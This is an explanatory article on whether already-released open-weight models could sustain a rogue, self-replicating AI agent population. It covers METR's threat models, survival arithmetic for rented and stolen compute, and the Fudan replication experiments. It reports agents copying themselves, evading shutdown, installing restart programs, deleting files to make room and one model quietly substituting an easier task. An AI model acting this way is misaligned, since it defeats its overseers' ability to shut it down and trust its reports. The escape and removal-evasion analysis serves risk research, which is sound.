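# Whether already-released open-weight models suffice for a self-sustaining AI agent population

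## What a self-sustaining population of AI agents would need

A self-sustaining population of AI agents is a group of AI programs that obtains its own computing power, stays online and replaces the copies it loses without a human operator. AI safety researchers discuss this hypothetical scenario as one way people could lose control of AI systems. According to *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of containment. Full escape, the category that would presumably include a self-sustaining population, had not happened as of October 2026.

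The agents in such a population would run on AI models. Anyone can already download many capable models, which nobody can recall. If those models suffice for a self-sustaining population, stopping new releases cannot prevent one from forming, and protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the companies that rent out computers. If today's models fall short, the next release could matter a great deal.

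### Models, weights and harnesses

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, so the weights store what the model has learned. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into memory and combines them with the user's text in a long series of multiplications, producing new text one fragment at a time. Anyone with the weights file and a large enough computer can do this without the developer's permission or knowledge.

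The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scale of access to AI models, from those that nobody outside the company can use to open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In between are models available through chatbots and programming interfaces, where the user sends text to the company's computers and gets text back. People often call open-weight models "open source", though most of their developers keep the training data and training code private.

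Open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The open-weight lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match an ability that a closed model already has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts this lag at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. The fixed stock is all the open-weight models public on a given date, assuming nobody adds to them afterwards.

A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to a harness (many papers say "scaffolding"), which is software that runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and keeps notes between steps. For example, if the model writes a command to list the files on a server, the harness runs it, adds the list to the model's next input and runs the model again. This loop continues until the task is finished or the agent gets stuck. Harnesses are ordinary programs, much smaller than the model's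 weights. As programmers improve them, already-released models can do more with the same weights.

### Why publication cannot be undone

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's 2025 releases. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. It also released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and people now download that model from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed this release if the model had turned out to be harmful.

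Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier for casual users, but this does little to stop determined ones. Copies that people have saved on their own drives or uploaded to other sites remain, and a corrected version replaces only the copies whose owners choose to update. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls release one-directional, since a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later but can never undo a release.

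Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues state that enough further training undoes any model's safeguards, and they mention thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified to remove them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) lists removable safeguards and irreversible release as the problems that current governance cannot handle.

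A sturdier defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The evidence that Casper and colleagues review suggests that this can work for whole fields of knowledge, such as the biology relevant to weapons. It works poorly for simple dispositions such as refusal, and nobody yet knows how well it works for skills with both harmful and useful applications, such as hacking. That gap matters for a self-sustaining population because most of what the agents would need to know is everyday system administration, such as how to rent a server, install software or restart a program that has crashed. Few programmers would want a model trained without that material.

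None of this proves that open release makes loss of control more likely. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. Their framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models itself. They undertake to add the risk if the evidence changes, but by then the models will already have been released.

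### The chain of requirements

An agent built on an open-weight model and running on a server with nobody in charge of it must do all of the following for its lineage to continue.

1. It must get money or machines. The agent can earn or steal money and pay a cloud company for computers (rented compute), or it can take over computers without their owners' permission (stolen compute). Rented machines bring a bill every month and an account that the company can close. Stolen ones are free, but only until the owner notices.
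2. It must install the model. A model with 120 billion weights fills 240 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or 60 gigabytes if someone has compressed each weight to half a byte, usually at some cost in quality. A typical laptop has perhaps 16 gigabytes of memory. Tse and colleagues point out that serving the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They have human wrongdoers in mind, but an agent looking for its own machines faces the same obstacle.
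3. It must keep the model running. Programs crash, disks fill up, passwords expire and software updates break things that used to work. Someone has to fix all this for weeks or months on end, and here the someone is the agent.
4. It must survive removal. Cloud companies suspend accounts, owners wipe infected machines, and the police may take an interest. Copies in several places with separate accounts are harder to remove than one copy, though they are also more work to maintain.
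5. It must make copies. Self-replication means setting up another running copy of the model and its harness that works independently of the original. The new copy then has to manage everything on this list itself.

Copying is in a sense the easy part, since computers copy files all the time, but it gets most of the attention. A copy also needs a machine to run on, and it lasts only as long as it keeps that machine. Whether the population survives depends on the replacement number, which is the average number of new working copies that one copy produces before it is lost. The population grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, however skilled each agent is at copying. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has since built an analysis of "rogue replication" around similar questions.

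Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the five steps and that failures are independent. It would complete all five about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). If it could try each step twice, the chance of failing any given step would drop to 1%, and it would complete all five about 95% of the time. In practice, a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first unless the agent works out what went wrong and changes its approach. The ability to recover from failure may therefore matter as much as skill at any one step.

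### Autonomous replication and adaptation

In July 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed a threat model named autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Its report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, uses the term for the combined ability of language-model agents to acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges outside the laboratory. To do this, an agent has to make money, use it to obtain computing power, install its own weights and scaffolding on new machines, and change its strategy when the current one fails.

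Resource acquisition is thus part of the definition, so an agent that copies itself flawlessly onto machines somebody else pays for does not yet have ARA. The 2023 definition deliberately does not require the agent to steal its own weights from its developer. This makes the definition easier for a closed model to meet, because getting the weights out of a guarded company could well be the hardest step. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. For an open-weight model the omission makes no difference, since the agent can download its own weights.

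METR gave its agents 12 separate tasks rather than the whole chain, and the agents of the time completed only the easiest. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), which reports a replication experiment at Fudan University in Shanghai, counts three of the 12 as relevant to self-replication. One of these was to write a script that starts the agent again whenever its machine restarts. The Fudan paper contrasts this piecemeal approach with an end-to-end test, in which the agent must complete every step in sequence. Piecemeal tests are cheaper and safer to run, but they can miss failures that arise only when one step depends on the one before. The Fudan experiment tested only copying end to end, and did not require the model to earn anything.

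Definitions of ARA also vary between organisations. Anthropic's, as the Fudan paper describes it, is whether a model can make "meaningful progress" towards accumulating resources, exploiting security flaws, deceiving humans and surviving without human help. This definition emphasises attacks more than METR's does, and it sets a lower bar by requiring progress rather than success. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model and reach different conclusions without either being wrong.

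Even by the strictest definition, ARA is an ability, and having it does not guarantee that a population of agents will sustain itself. Agents with ARA could still die out if cloud companies and the owners of hijacked machines removed them faster than they replicated.

### What counts as an AI copying itself

"An AI copied itself" can describe different events, only some of which are relevant to whether open-weight models could sustain a population.

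In weight copying, an agent copies its own model's weights to another computer, adds a harness and runs the new agent. The new agent has the same abilities as the old one and needs nothing further from the developer. If the first agent could copy itself, the second can too in principle, and the process can repeat indefinitely.

An agent can also install a model other than its own. In one of METR's 2023 tasks, agents running on closed models tried to set up GPT-J, a small and much weaker open-weight model, on a rented server. Success at such a task shows that the closed model can install software, but not that the open-weight model could install anything in turn. If it cannot, replication stops after one generation.

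In prompt copying, the agent copies its instructions, notes and harness to a new machine, but not the model's weights. The new copy sends its text to a model running on a company's computers. METR also had a similar task, which was to write an agent around OpenAI's hosted models. Prompt copying is far easier than weight copying because the new machine can be small and cheap. But every copy depends on an account with the company, and if the company closes the accounts, all the copies stop together. Open-weight models reduce this dependence, since several companies may host the same model and an agent that loses one account can try another company. It still needs a host that will accept it and a way to pay. A population is much harder to stop if it can move to its own copy of the weights when hosts turn it away.

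### Could it, and would it?

A model's capability is what it can do when instructed, and its propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both as things to assess for loss of control, and a finding about one is easily mistaken for a finding about the other. METR's 2023 report measured only capability. When a model copies itself because researchers asked it to, they learn that it can, but very little about whether it would have done so unprompted.

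A capable open-weight model may be unsafe to publish even if it has no inclination to spread, because its inclinations are partly up to whoever downloads it. Out of millions of downloaders, only one needs to remove the refusals, write instructions to earn money and multiply, and start the program. The lack of such an inclination is more reassuring in a closed model, because the developer decides how to train it and can watch how people use it.

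A population also depends on its agents' propensity to keep pursuing its aim for months, across many copies. Agents that drift off the task or refuse halfway through will die out, just as agents that run out of money will. The person who starts the population can leave, because "no human operator" describes how the population keeps going, whatever its origin. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misuse, where humans intend the harm, from misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not want, and adds that most real cases will mix the two. One example would be a population that someone launches for profit and then abandons.

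A loose precedent came well before language models. In November 1988, a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program onto the early internet. It spread to thousands of computers within about a day, much faster than he had intended, and he could not call it back. Administrators cleared it out within days by closing the few security holes it relied on. This worked because the program could not find new ones.

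## Threat models and the arithmetic of survival

The Morris worm died out because administrators removed its copies faster than it could make new ones. To survive, a population of AI agents would have to make copies at least as fast as people removed them. Whether it could depends on how much a copy earns, what its machine costs, how often it can take over another machine and how long it runs before someone shuts it down. People reasoned about these quantities in prose and simple algebra well before anyone had measured them.

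### METR's threat model

In November 2024 METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. A year later, in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR defined rogue replication as the ability of AI systems to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to evade shutdown. Unlike METR's 2023 definition of ARA, this one lists evading shutdown separately and refers to copying only through the word "replication".

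METR treats rogue replication as one of two precursors to a serious risk of AI takeover. The other is AI systems speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. METR thinks the risk of takeover is probably low as long as AI systems can do neither, though it allows for other routes to takeover, such as sabotage inside AI companies.

In the same evaluation, METR judged that OpenAI's models were very unlikely to manage rogue replication in the following six months. Its argument starts from a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled human's working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. METR extrapolated the trend aggressively to get a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and thought most other extrapolations would stay below 20 hours. One of the tasks it puts above 20 hours is setting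 up a language model to keep running through hardware failures, which is close to what an agent would have to do to maintain its own model on a rented server.

METR also expected that a rogue agent would need to be far more reliable than one doing programming exercises, because fraud investigators and the police would be trying to catch it. Agents do worse in messy settings than on benchmarks. Some that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine.

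This argument is out of date, because the forecast covered only six months and the best closed models have since passed 20 hours. If open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates, the best open-weight models of December 2026 should be at least about as good as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but they may still fall short of 20 hours. Passing 20 hours would not show that a model is capable enough, since METR held only that models below that level were not, and did not say how far above it they would have to be. The evaluation also excluded misuse, although a person launching agents on purpose is one of the likelier ways for an open-weight population to start.

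METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a related danger, rogue deployments, in which agents that an AI company uses internally start running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. METR acknowledges as a weakness that any of the companies could have withdrawn silently before publication.

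The finding only partly applies to open-weight models. Agents inside a company can use its computers without paying rent, but they must hide from the security team that controls those machines. An open-weight population has to find its own machines and faces many separate opponents, most of whom are not looking for it.

By September 2026, METR had real incidents to discuss. Its president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

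### Rented compute

Suppose that every copy rents one machine. It earns e dollars a day and pays c dollars a day in running costs, which leaves e − c. Starting a new copy costs k dollars, so the surplus pays for (e − c) / k new copies a day. Each day the copy also has a chance d of losing its machine for good, which means that it lasts 1/d days on average. Multiplying the number of new copies per day by the average number of days gives the replacement number R:

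R = (e − c) / (k × d)

In an invented example, a copy earns $50 a day, its machine costs $36 a day, starting a new copy costs $100, and 5% of copies disappear each day. The average copy lasts 20 days and saves $14 a day, or $280 in all. That is enough to start 2.8 successors, so the population grows. If income falls to $40 a day, the average copy saves only $80 in its lifetime, enough for 0.8 successors (R = 0.8), and the population dies out even though every copy still earns more than its machine costs.

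| Change to the example | e | c | k | d | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $36 | $100 | 5% | 2.8 |
| Lower income | $40 | $36 | $100 | 5% | 0.8 |
| Dearer machine | $50 | $45 | $100 | 5% | 1.0 |
| Costlier start | $50 | $36 | $280 | 5% | 1.0 |
| Faster removal | $50 | $36 | $100 | 14% | 1.0 |

To hold the population steady (R = 1), a copy must earn c + (k × d). In the example this is $41 a day, with $36 for rent and $5 towards a replacement. An experiment in which an agent covers its server bill therefore doesn't show that a population of such agents would last.

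With the same numbers, at $50 a day each copy produces 0.14 new copies daily and 5% of existing copies disappear, so the population grows 9% a day and doubles in about eight days. At $40 it shrinks by 1% a day and takes 69 days to halve, so someone who discovered it in its second month could easily mistake it for a stable population.

The starting cost k is the full cost of getting a new copy working, including the deposit, the price of opening an account and the rent during installation. It also includes failed attempts, so if each attempt costs $50 and half fail, k is $100. Downloading the model adds very little, since 60 gigabytes takes eight minutes over a one-gigabit connection.

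Luck matters while the population is small. If new copies appear at random times at the average rate, a lineage that starts from a single copy with R = 2.8 has a 36% chance (1/R) of dying out. Starting with ten copies that survive or fail independently cuts that to about 1 in 30,000. The formula for R also assumes that copies pool their money. If each copy keeps its own savings and loses them along with its machine, R drops from 2.8 to about 2.3.

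### What a machine costs

Of the four quantities, only c can be looked up in published prices. The $36 a day in the example is $1.50 an hour, roughly the price of renting one graphics processor (GPU) with enough memory to run a mid-sized open-weight model. A model with 120 billion weights, compressed to 60 gigabytes, fits on one 96-gigabyte card with room for working memory. According to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which collects offers from the marketplaces RunPod and Vast.ai, two versions of such a card typically cost $1.38 and $1.46 an hour on 14 November 2026, or $33 to $35 a day. The cheapest offers were 80 cents and $1.00 an hour.

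Faster chips cost more. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, lists Massed Compute's October rental prices as $1.35 an hour for an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, and $2.73 for its successor, the H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) takes its H100 figure from an index of transactions, and also gives a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers. The newer B200 was priced at $9.52 an hour, or about $228 a day, in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). *Cloud GPU Rental*, a price index that earns affiliate commissions, showed a 192-gigabyte card for only 50 cents an hour on 3 December.

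On the A100, the example's population of agents earning $50 a day grows. On the H100, each agent loses about $16 a day and cannot sustain itself unless the faster chip lets it earn more. That is quite possible, because one machine can serve several agents at once and a faster chip can serve more of them. Strictly, e and c are the income and cost of a machine and everything running on it.

Models that need more memory, however, cost more to run. Without compression, the same 120-billion-weight model needs three 96-gigabyte cards, at about $100 a day. A trillion-weight model needs six, at about $200 a day, even when compressed to half a byte per weight. Larger models are generally more capable and might earn more, but they have to earn several times as much to break even. A smaller model that does routine, saleable work well enough could therefore have a higher R than the best open-weight model,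 making it more likely to sustain a population.

Rental prices can also rise quickly. The cheapest A100 on Vast.ai went from about 27 cents to 53 cents an hour in the week to 14 November, and in the example a 25% rise in rent is enough to stop all growth. These are prices for ordinary customers. An agent that cannot pass an identity check may have to rent through a middleman or from one of the few hosts that do not require one.

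### Stolen compute

A population that takes over machines without permission pays no rent, so money drops out of the formula. What counts is how many suitable machines a copy finds per day, what share of them it manages to take over and install itself on, and how quickly the owners get them back:

R = (suitable targets found per day × success rate) / d

If a copy finds two suitable machines a day, succeeds with one in ten, and has a 10% daily chance of removal, R is 2. If owners notice sooner and the daily chance of removal is 25%, R is 0.8. Epidemiologists calculate the spread of a disease the same way, dividing the rate at which a patient infects others by the rate at which patients recover. An agent could also use both routes, earning money on stolen machines and spending it to rent more machines. The rates at which the two routes produce copies then add together, so a population could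 grow even if neither theft nor earnings would sustain it alone.

Criminals have long controlled large networks of hijacked home computers, but most of these are not suitable because they have too little memory for a mid-sized model. A copy needs a machine with a large GPU that it can reach over the internet and break into. Such machines are expensive, and their owners tend to notice when someone else is using them, so the most suitable targets may also have the highest d. Smaller models widen the choice of targets but probably lower the success rate.

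Estimates that ignore these limits can be very large. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, built a public simulator that extrapolates from its own replication experiments. Live in the Future reports that, under the most favourable conditions, the simulator gives 13,000 copies in twelve hours for agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model. Palisade presents this figure as an upper bound, not a forecast. At that rate, the population doubles every 53 minutes, and another twelve hours of growth would require about 169 million suitable machines.

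### What the formulas leave out

This kind of algebra can show which quantities decide the outcome and how they trade off against each other, but not what their values are. The examples above use invented values, and a modest change to one of them turns growth into extinction. The algebra also treats the quantities as constants, although in practice each would change as the population grew.

A cloud company that finds one copy can search for others that pay or behave in the same way, which raises d for all of them. In the rented example, growth stops when d rises from 5% to 14% a day, which cuts the average life of a copy from 20 days to about seven. Agents can adapt too, and a better harness might lower d again.

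Removal is also likely to come in waves. The copies share the same weights and nearly the same harness, so a method that works against one may remove most of the others within hours. A population that grows 9% a day needs about 27 days to recover from losing 90% of its copies, so one such sweep a month would roughly hold it level. A sweep that removed every copy would end the population, however high R had been. The 1-in-30,000 chance of extinction for ten founders assumed that each survived or failed independently, which is far from true for copies of one program on one cloud service. Varying the hosts and the software would reduce this risk but raise k.

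Copies compete with each other for customers, victims and machines. Suppose all the work such agents can find is worth $1 million a day. Each copy needs $41 a day to hold the population steady, so growth stops at about 24,000 copies however well they replicate. If they bid up the price of GPUs, c rises and growth stops at a smaller population.

Agents that spread by theft also run out of targets, as they use up the easiest machines first and owners repair others once news of the attacks spreads. If R is 2 when every suitable machine is still open, it falls to 1 once half of them are occupied or repaired. New security holes add targets, and a language-model agent, unlike the Morris worm, might find some of them itself.

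### The Rogue Replication Timeline

Alvin Anestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a work of fiction, is the most detailed attempt to put dates and population figures on the threat. It branches off from *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds increasingly powerful models named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on.

In Anestrand's version, a company develops the first model able to replicate across cloud services in early 2026. The first wave of rogue AIs comes about six months later, when someone openly releases a sufficiently capable model, so the open-weight lag sets the starting date. Some people run the model carelessly. Others deliberately send it out with instructions to multiply and some starting cryptocurrency, so the founding copies are given their k.

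By November 2026 about 100,000 instances are running. About 70% aim to make money, 20% do state-backed cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous aims and 3% aim to cause destruction. These proportions follow from the replacement number. Agents that concentrate on earning have the most to spend on new copies, while destructive ones stay rare because governments hunt them first. Governments cannot remove the whole population without shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much, so they start building systems to monitor computing power instead.

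In early 2027 the weights of the much stronger Agent-2 leak, partly because a cloud provider realises what its unusual customers are running and sells access to it. Agent-2 soon replaces most of the older rogue AIs, and the population reaches about a million. Cloud companies must now check their customers' identities thoroughly, but many agents get round the checks by hacking or with human help. A reply below the post, apparently by Anestrand, puts the maximum at a few million instances, because Agent-2 is so large that computing power runs short.

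With the illustrative values from the rented formula, each copy costs $41 a day, so 100,000 copies would cost about $1.5 billion a year and a million would cost about $15 billion. Larger models like Agent-2 would cost far more. In the scenario, state funding and stolen machines would cover part of this, but most of the agents cover their costs from what they earn. The scenario therefore depends more on its assumption about income than on its assumption about copying.

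The scenario's first date, November 2026, has passed and was wrong. Sourbut found that no full escape had happened as of October, and the scenario's hundred thousand publicly known rogue AIs would be hard to overlook in reality. The missed date is weaker evidence about whether such an escape is possible. The open-weight models may not be good enough, nobody may have made a serious attempt, or some attempts may have failed unnoticed with R below 1.

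One commenter objected that Anestrand underestimates what agents could gain by persuading people, and expected many agents to build groups of human supporters early. A supporter with a bank account and an identity document can lower both k and d. Anestrand apparently replied, conceding that some agents might do this and pointing to the AI rights movement in the story.

Another commenter proposed that OpenBrain have Agent-2 examine each model that other developers release. If the model was misaligned, or if terrorists could retrain it for their purposes, OpenBrain would lobby for laws against open release. Otherwise, the commenter reasoned, the model would be harmless. This might catch a dangerous model early, but it would help only if done before release, and a model that passed could still prove dangerous with a better harness.

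In *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, Anestrand prepared for the scenario by comparing four earlier stories, which differ mainly in how capable the escaped system is. In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an AI buys computing power with the proceeds of a cryptocurrency scheme, takes over a billion devices and uses them to train itself into something much stronger. In *AI and Leviathan*, several weak agents leak and spread as malware, mainly causing websites and governments to close themselves off. Anestrand sides with the modest version for the early period and calls the first rogue AIs "too dumb to be a major concern". In that story, a population can sustain itself for more than a year without coming close to taking over anything.

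### How much power a population would gain

Some sceptics accept that such populations could form but doubt that they would matter much. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the closed frontier and expects that gap to persist. It argues that the takeover threat from open models therefore stays limited if the closed ones are aligned. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls rogue AIs a real concern but holds that they would not gain much power by spreading across the internet. It recommends worrying more about AI systems that influential institutions deploy.

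Both arguments concern takeover, but a population could do a lot of harm well short of that. A few thousand agents living off fraud would be a lasting nuisance even if they never became more powerful. The six-month gap would also help less against them than against agents competing for world power, because defenders with better models still have to find the copies, which may be on machines they have no right to enter.

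*The next ecology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that making the internet safe from self-replicating programs would take cooperation from every country with substantial data centres, and that this is harder to get than an agreement between the United States and China. In the formulas, d varies from place to place. Cloud companies in most countries could push R well below 1 on their own machines, and the population would still survive if R stayed above 1 on a few uncooperative hosts elsewhere. Copies there could keep sending new ones to the rest of the world.

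## Experiments in which a model copies itself to a machine it already controls

The formula for rented compute assumes that an agent that controls a machine can get a copy of itself running on it. In 2024 and 2025, two research groups in Shanghai tested this assumption by giving agents control of a machine and observing what they did.

### The Fudan trials of December 2024

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), from Fudan University, made the first claim of success. It reported that agents running on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, had made working copies of themselves without human help. A trial counted as a success if the agent created a separate agent that had the same functionality and kept running afterwards. The agent therefore had to start two programs, the harness and a server that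 runs the model. Pan and colleagues chose open-weight models because an agent on a closed model cannot copy its own weights.

The harness gave the model three tools, which let it run commands, read messages from background programs and declare the task finished. Before each action, the model had to write down how it understood the situation, what it still lacked, what it had learned and its next three steps. According to a log of one successful Qwen trial in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, the harness also included an instruction never to give up. The agent's folder already held the weights and the scripts for starting both programs.

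The first runs used two computers on a local network, each with mid-range GPUs and a compressed version of the model. An agent on one computer copied itself to the other, but Pan and colleagues gave no success rate for these runs. For safety, they then moved to a single isolated machine with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, enough to run two uncompressed copies at once. All the published success rates come from this machine, where they instructed the agents to make a copy "on the local device", so no agent in the counted trials moved to another computer.

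Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten, sometimes after more than 30 steps. With so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals for the underlying success rates are wide, from about 19% to 81% for Llama and from 56% to 99.7% for Qwen. Pan and colleagues suggest that Qwen did better because it looked for feedback from its background programs more often. That may be right, but two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in seven by chance.

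Neither model refused in any trial. Llama failed three of its trials because it lacked a correct procedure for replicating. For example, it left out the model server that the copy needed, and then either struggled with a copy that could not respond or started a dummy server in place of the model. In another failed trial, an agent could not start the copy's model server. It shut down its own server in case that server was occupying the network port the copy needed, which ended the agent as well. Running the original and the copy on one machine probably made this failure more likely, since a copy on a separate computer would not have competed with the original for ports.

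The agents could also recover from setbacks. In one successful trial, the usual tools for checking whether a port was free were missing, so the agent wrote a program to check. It needed about seven rounds to get the program working, but only two when it had to check another port later.

### Avoiding shutdown and starting a chain

Pan and colleagues then built two scenarios that they considered more threatening. In one, they played a malicious user who modifies the agent, adding code to detect a shutdown and prompt the model to replicate before it happens. The original shut down and a copy survived, with the same code in its start-up script. The model did the copying, but the added code detected the shutdown and determined the response.

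In the other scenario, the agent's instructions were to copy itself and then tell the copy to do the same. The paper reports successes with both models, which confirms that a copy can inherit the ability to copy itself, but it gives no success rate for either scenario. The rate would matter a good deal for a chain of copies. If each copy succeeds 90% of the time, a chain reaches ten generations about 35% of the time, and if each succeeds half the time, about one chain in a thousand gets that far. A population could retry and branch, so it would not depend on an unbroken chain.

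### Thirty-two models

The Fudan group's larger experiment, published in March 2025 as *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, ran ten trials for each of 32 open-weight models. The original and the copy again shared one physical server, but they ran in separate containers, isolated environments that each behave like a separate computer. The agent had to log in to a service with details from its instructions, obtain a new container, transfer its files, install the missing software and start both programs. The researchers deliberately left some necessary packages off the list of required software, so the agent had to notice that they were missing. Models with more than 30 billion weights had two hours to finish, and smaller ones had 40 minutes. A tester then sent the copy a greeting to check that it answered.

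Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once, though the paper's discussion gives the number as nine. Qwen 2.5 32B and Mistral Large, which has 123 billion weights, each succeeded in seven of ten trials (confidence interval 35% to 93%). The smallest successful model was Qwen 2.5 14B, whose success rate the paper gives as 10% in one place and 30% in another. The paper also notes that a model of this size can run on a personal computer, although in the trials it ran on a data-centre GPU.

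The copy's container had one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Mistral Large fits on that GPU only in compressed form, and the name of a start-up script in one of the logs suggests the researchers had compressed it. If so, a model with 123 billion weights could copy itself to a machine that rented for roughly $32 a day in October 2026.

Success rates had a correlation of 0.69 with scores on LiveBench, a general benchmark, and no model that averaged below about 39 succeeded. Newer open-weight models generally score higher on such benchmarks, so most of those released since the experiment would probably succeed more often. The 21 models that failed all ten trials may include some that can copy themselves, because a model with a true success rate as high as 31% could fail ten times in a row. Some of the successful models had been public since June 2024 and would remain available if new releases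 stopped.

The researchers also tested Qwen 2.5 72B on target machines with missing software, occupied network ports or a full disk. It still copied itself, partly by stopping other services and deleting existing files. In another test, they told the agent to stop anyone from killing its process, and it set up a background program that restarted the agent whenever it stopped.

In one scenario, the agent was not told to replicate. It received instructions to keep the system running and preserve its ongoing processes, along with a file announcing that, because of the risk of self-replication, an upgrade would permanently shut down the old version of the system. The agent copied itself to another server. This was a single trial, and both the instructions and the mention of self-replication strongly suggested copying. The agent may simply have thought the user wanted it to copy itself.

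### Why OpenAI and Google reported less ability

At about the same time, Google reported that its Gemini 1.0 models completed none of the tasks in a similar evaluation, and OpenAI reported that o1 and o3-mini did not pass its main replication tasks. The difference is surprising because the models in the Fudan study ranked lower on several public leaderboards. The Fudan follow-up describes what each laboratory required its models to do.

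| Test | Model to install | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2025 | Its own | Log in with supplied details, transfer its files to a second container and start the copy |
| OpenAI, o1 | Mistral 7B | Serve the model in OpenAI's format; in a separate task, build a server that checks its users through the Bitcoin network |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 1.0 | Mistral 7B | Run the model on a Google Cloud machine; in a separate task, adapt a web-browsing agent to a local model |
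| METR, 2023 | GPT-J | Configure a rented server, install software and write simple code |

The Fudan agents copied an installation that already worked, using scripts written for it. The other agents had to set up a model they had never run. That may well be harder, even though Mistral 7B is small, because the agent has no working example to follow. The follow-up argues that its self-copying task covers the same skills and is more worrying, since the copy can replicate in turn and a Mistral 7B installation cannot. The copy's ability to replicate does make success more worrying, but it doesn't make the two tasks equally hard.

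OpenAI also graded strictly. In several runs that appeared to pass, o1 had quietly used an easier model than Mistral 7B, and OpenAI counted these as failures. Google's result may be partly due to the age of Gemini 1.0, which came out in December 2023, before any of the models in the Fudan experiments.

The Fudan group blames the harness, arguing that the companies failed to draw out what their models could do and published too little about their methods for anyone to check. A better harness can make a large difference, and Fudan's required more planning than most. But the group describes its own harness inconsistently. The follow-up calls it generic, with no special features for dangerous abilities, while Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, the project's website, says that the group optimised it to draw out as much ability as possible. The website also claims that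 the experiments used "the same evaluation protocol" as OpenAI and Google, which would not be quite true if the group had optimised the harness in this way. Outsiders could not settle the matter by running o1 on Fudan's task, because they did not have o1's weights to copy.

The companies were also assessing a broader capability than the Fudan trials tested. OpenAI's highest risk level for autonomy included a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild". A model could pass every Fudan trial and still be far from that level.

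### Objections and replies

Ten trials per model is a small sample. Pan and colleagues reply that a success rate of 50% or more makes luck an unlikely explanation. They are right if the claim is only that these models can copy themselves, since one clean success would show that. Estimating how fast a population could grow requires a more precise success rate. If each attempt at starting a copy costs $50, a working copy costs about $56 at a 90% success rate and about $263 at 19%, the bottom of Llama's interval. The higher cost would almost stop growth in the earlier example of agents earning $50 a day.

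The agents also had explicit instructions to copy themselves, so the main trials tested capability, not propensity. Pan and colleagues answer that a malicious user could give the same instruction, or an agent might encounter it hidden in a web page. This is a good answer for open-weight models, since only one of the many people who download them has to give the instruction.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers supplied both the files and the machine. Supplying the files was reasonable, because an open-weight model's weights are free to download and the person who launches the first agent can include the harness. But supplying the machine left untested whether an agent could obtain one itself. The follow-up does list "resource acquisition" as its first milestone, but an agent passes it by logging in to a local service with details it has already received. It pays nothing, and no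 company checks its identity. The Fudan group treats getting resources and copying as separate abilities, and correctly points out that people increasingly give agents access to other computers for convenience, but the owners of those computers can revoke that access.

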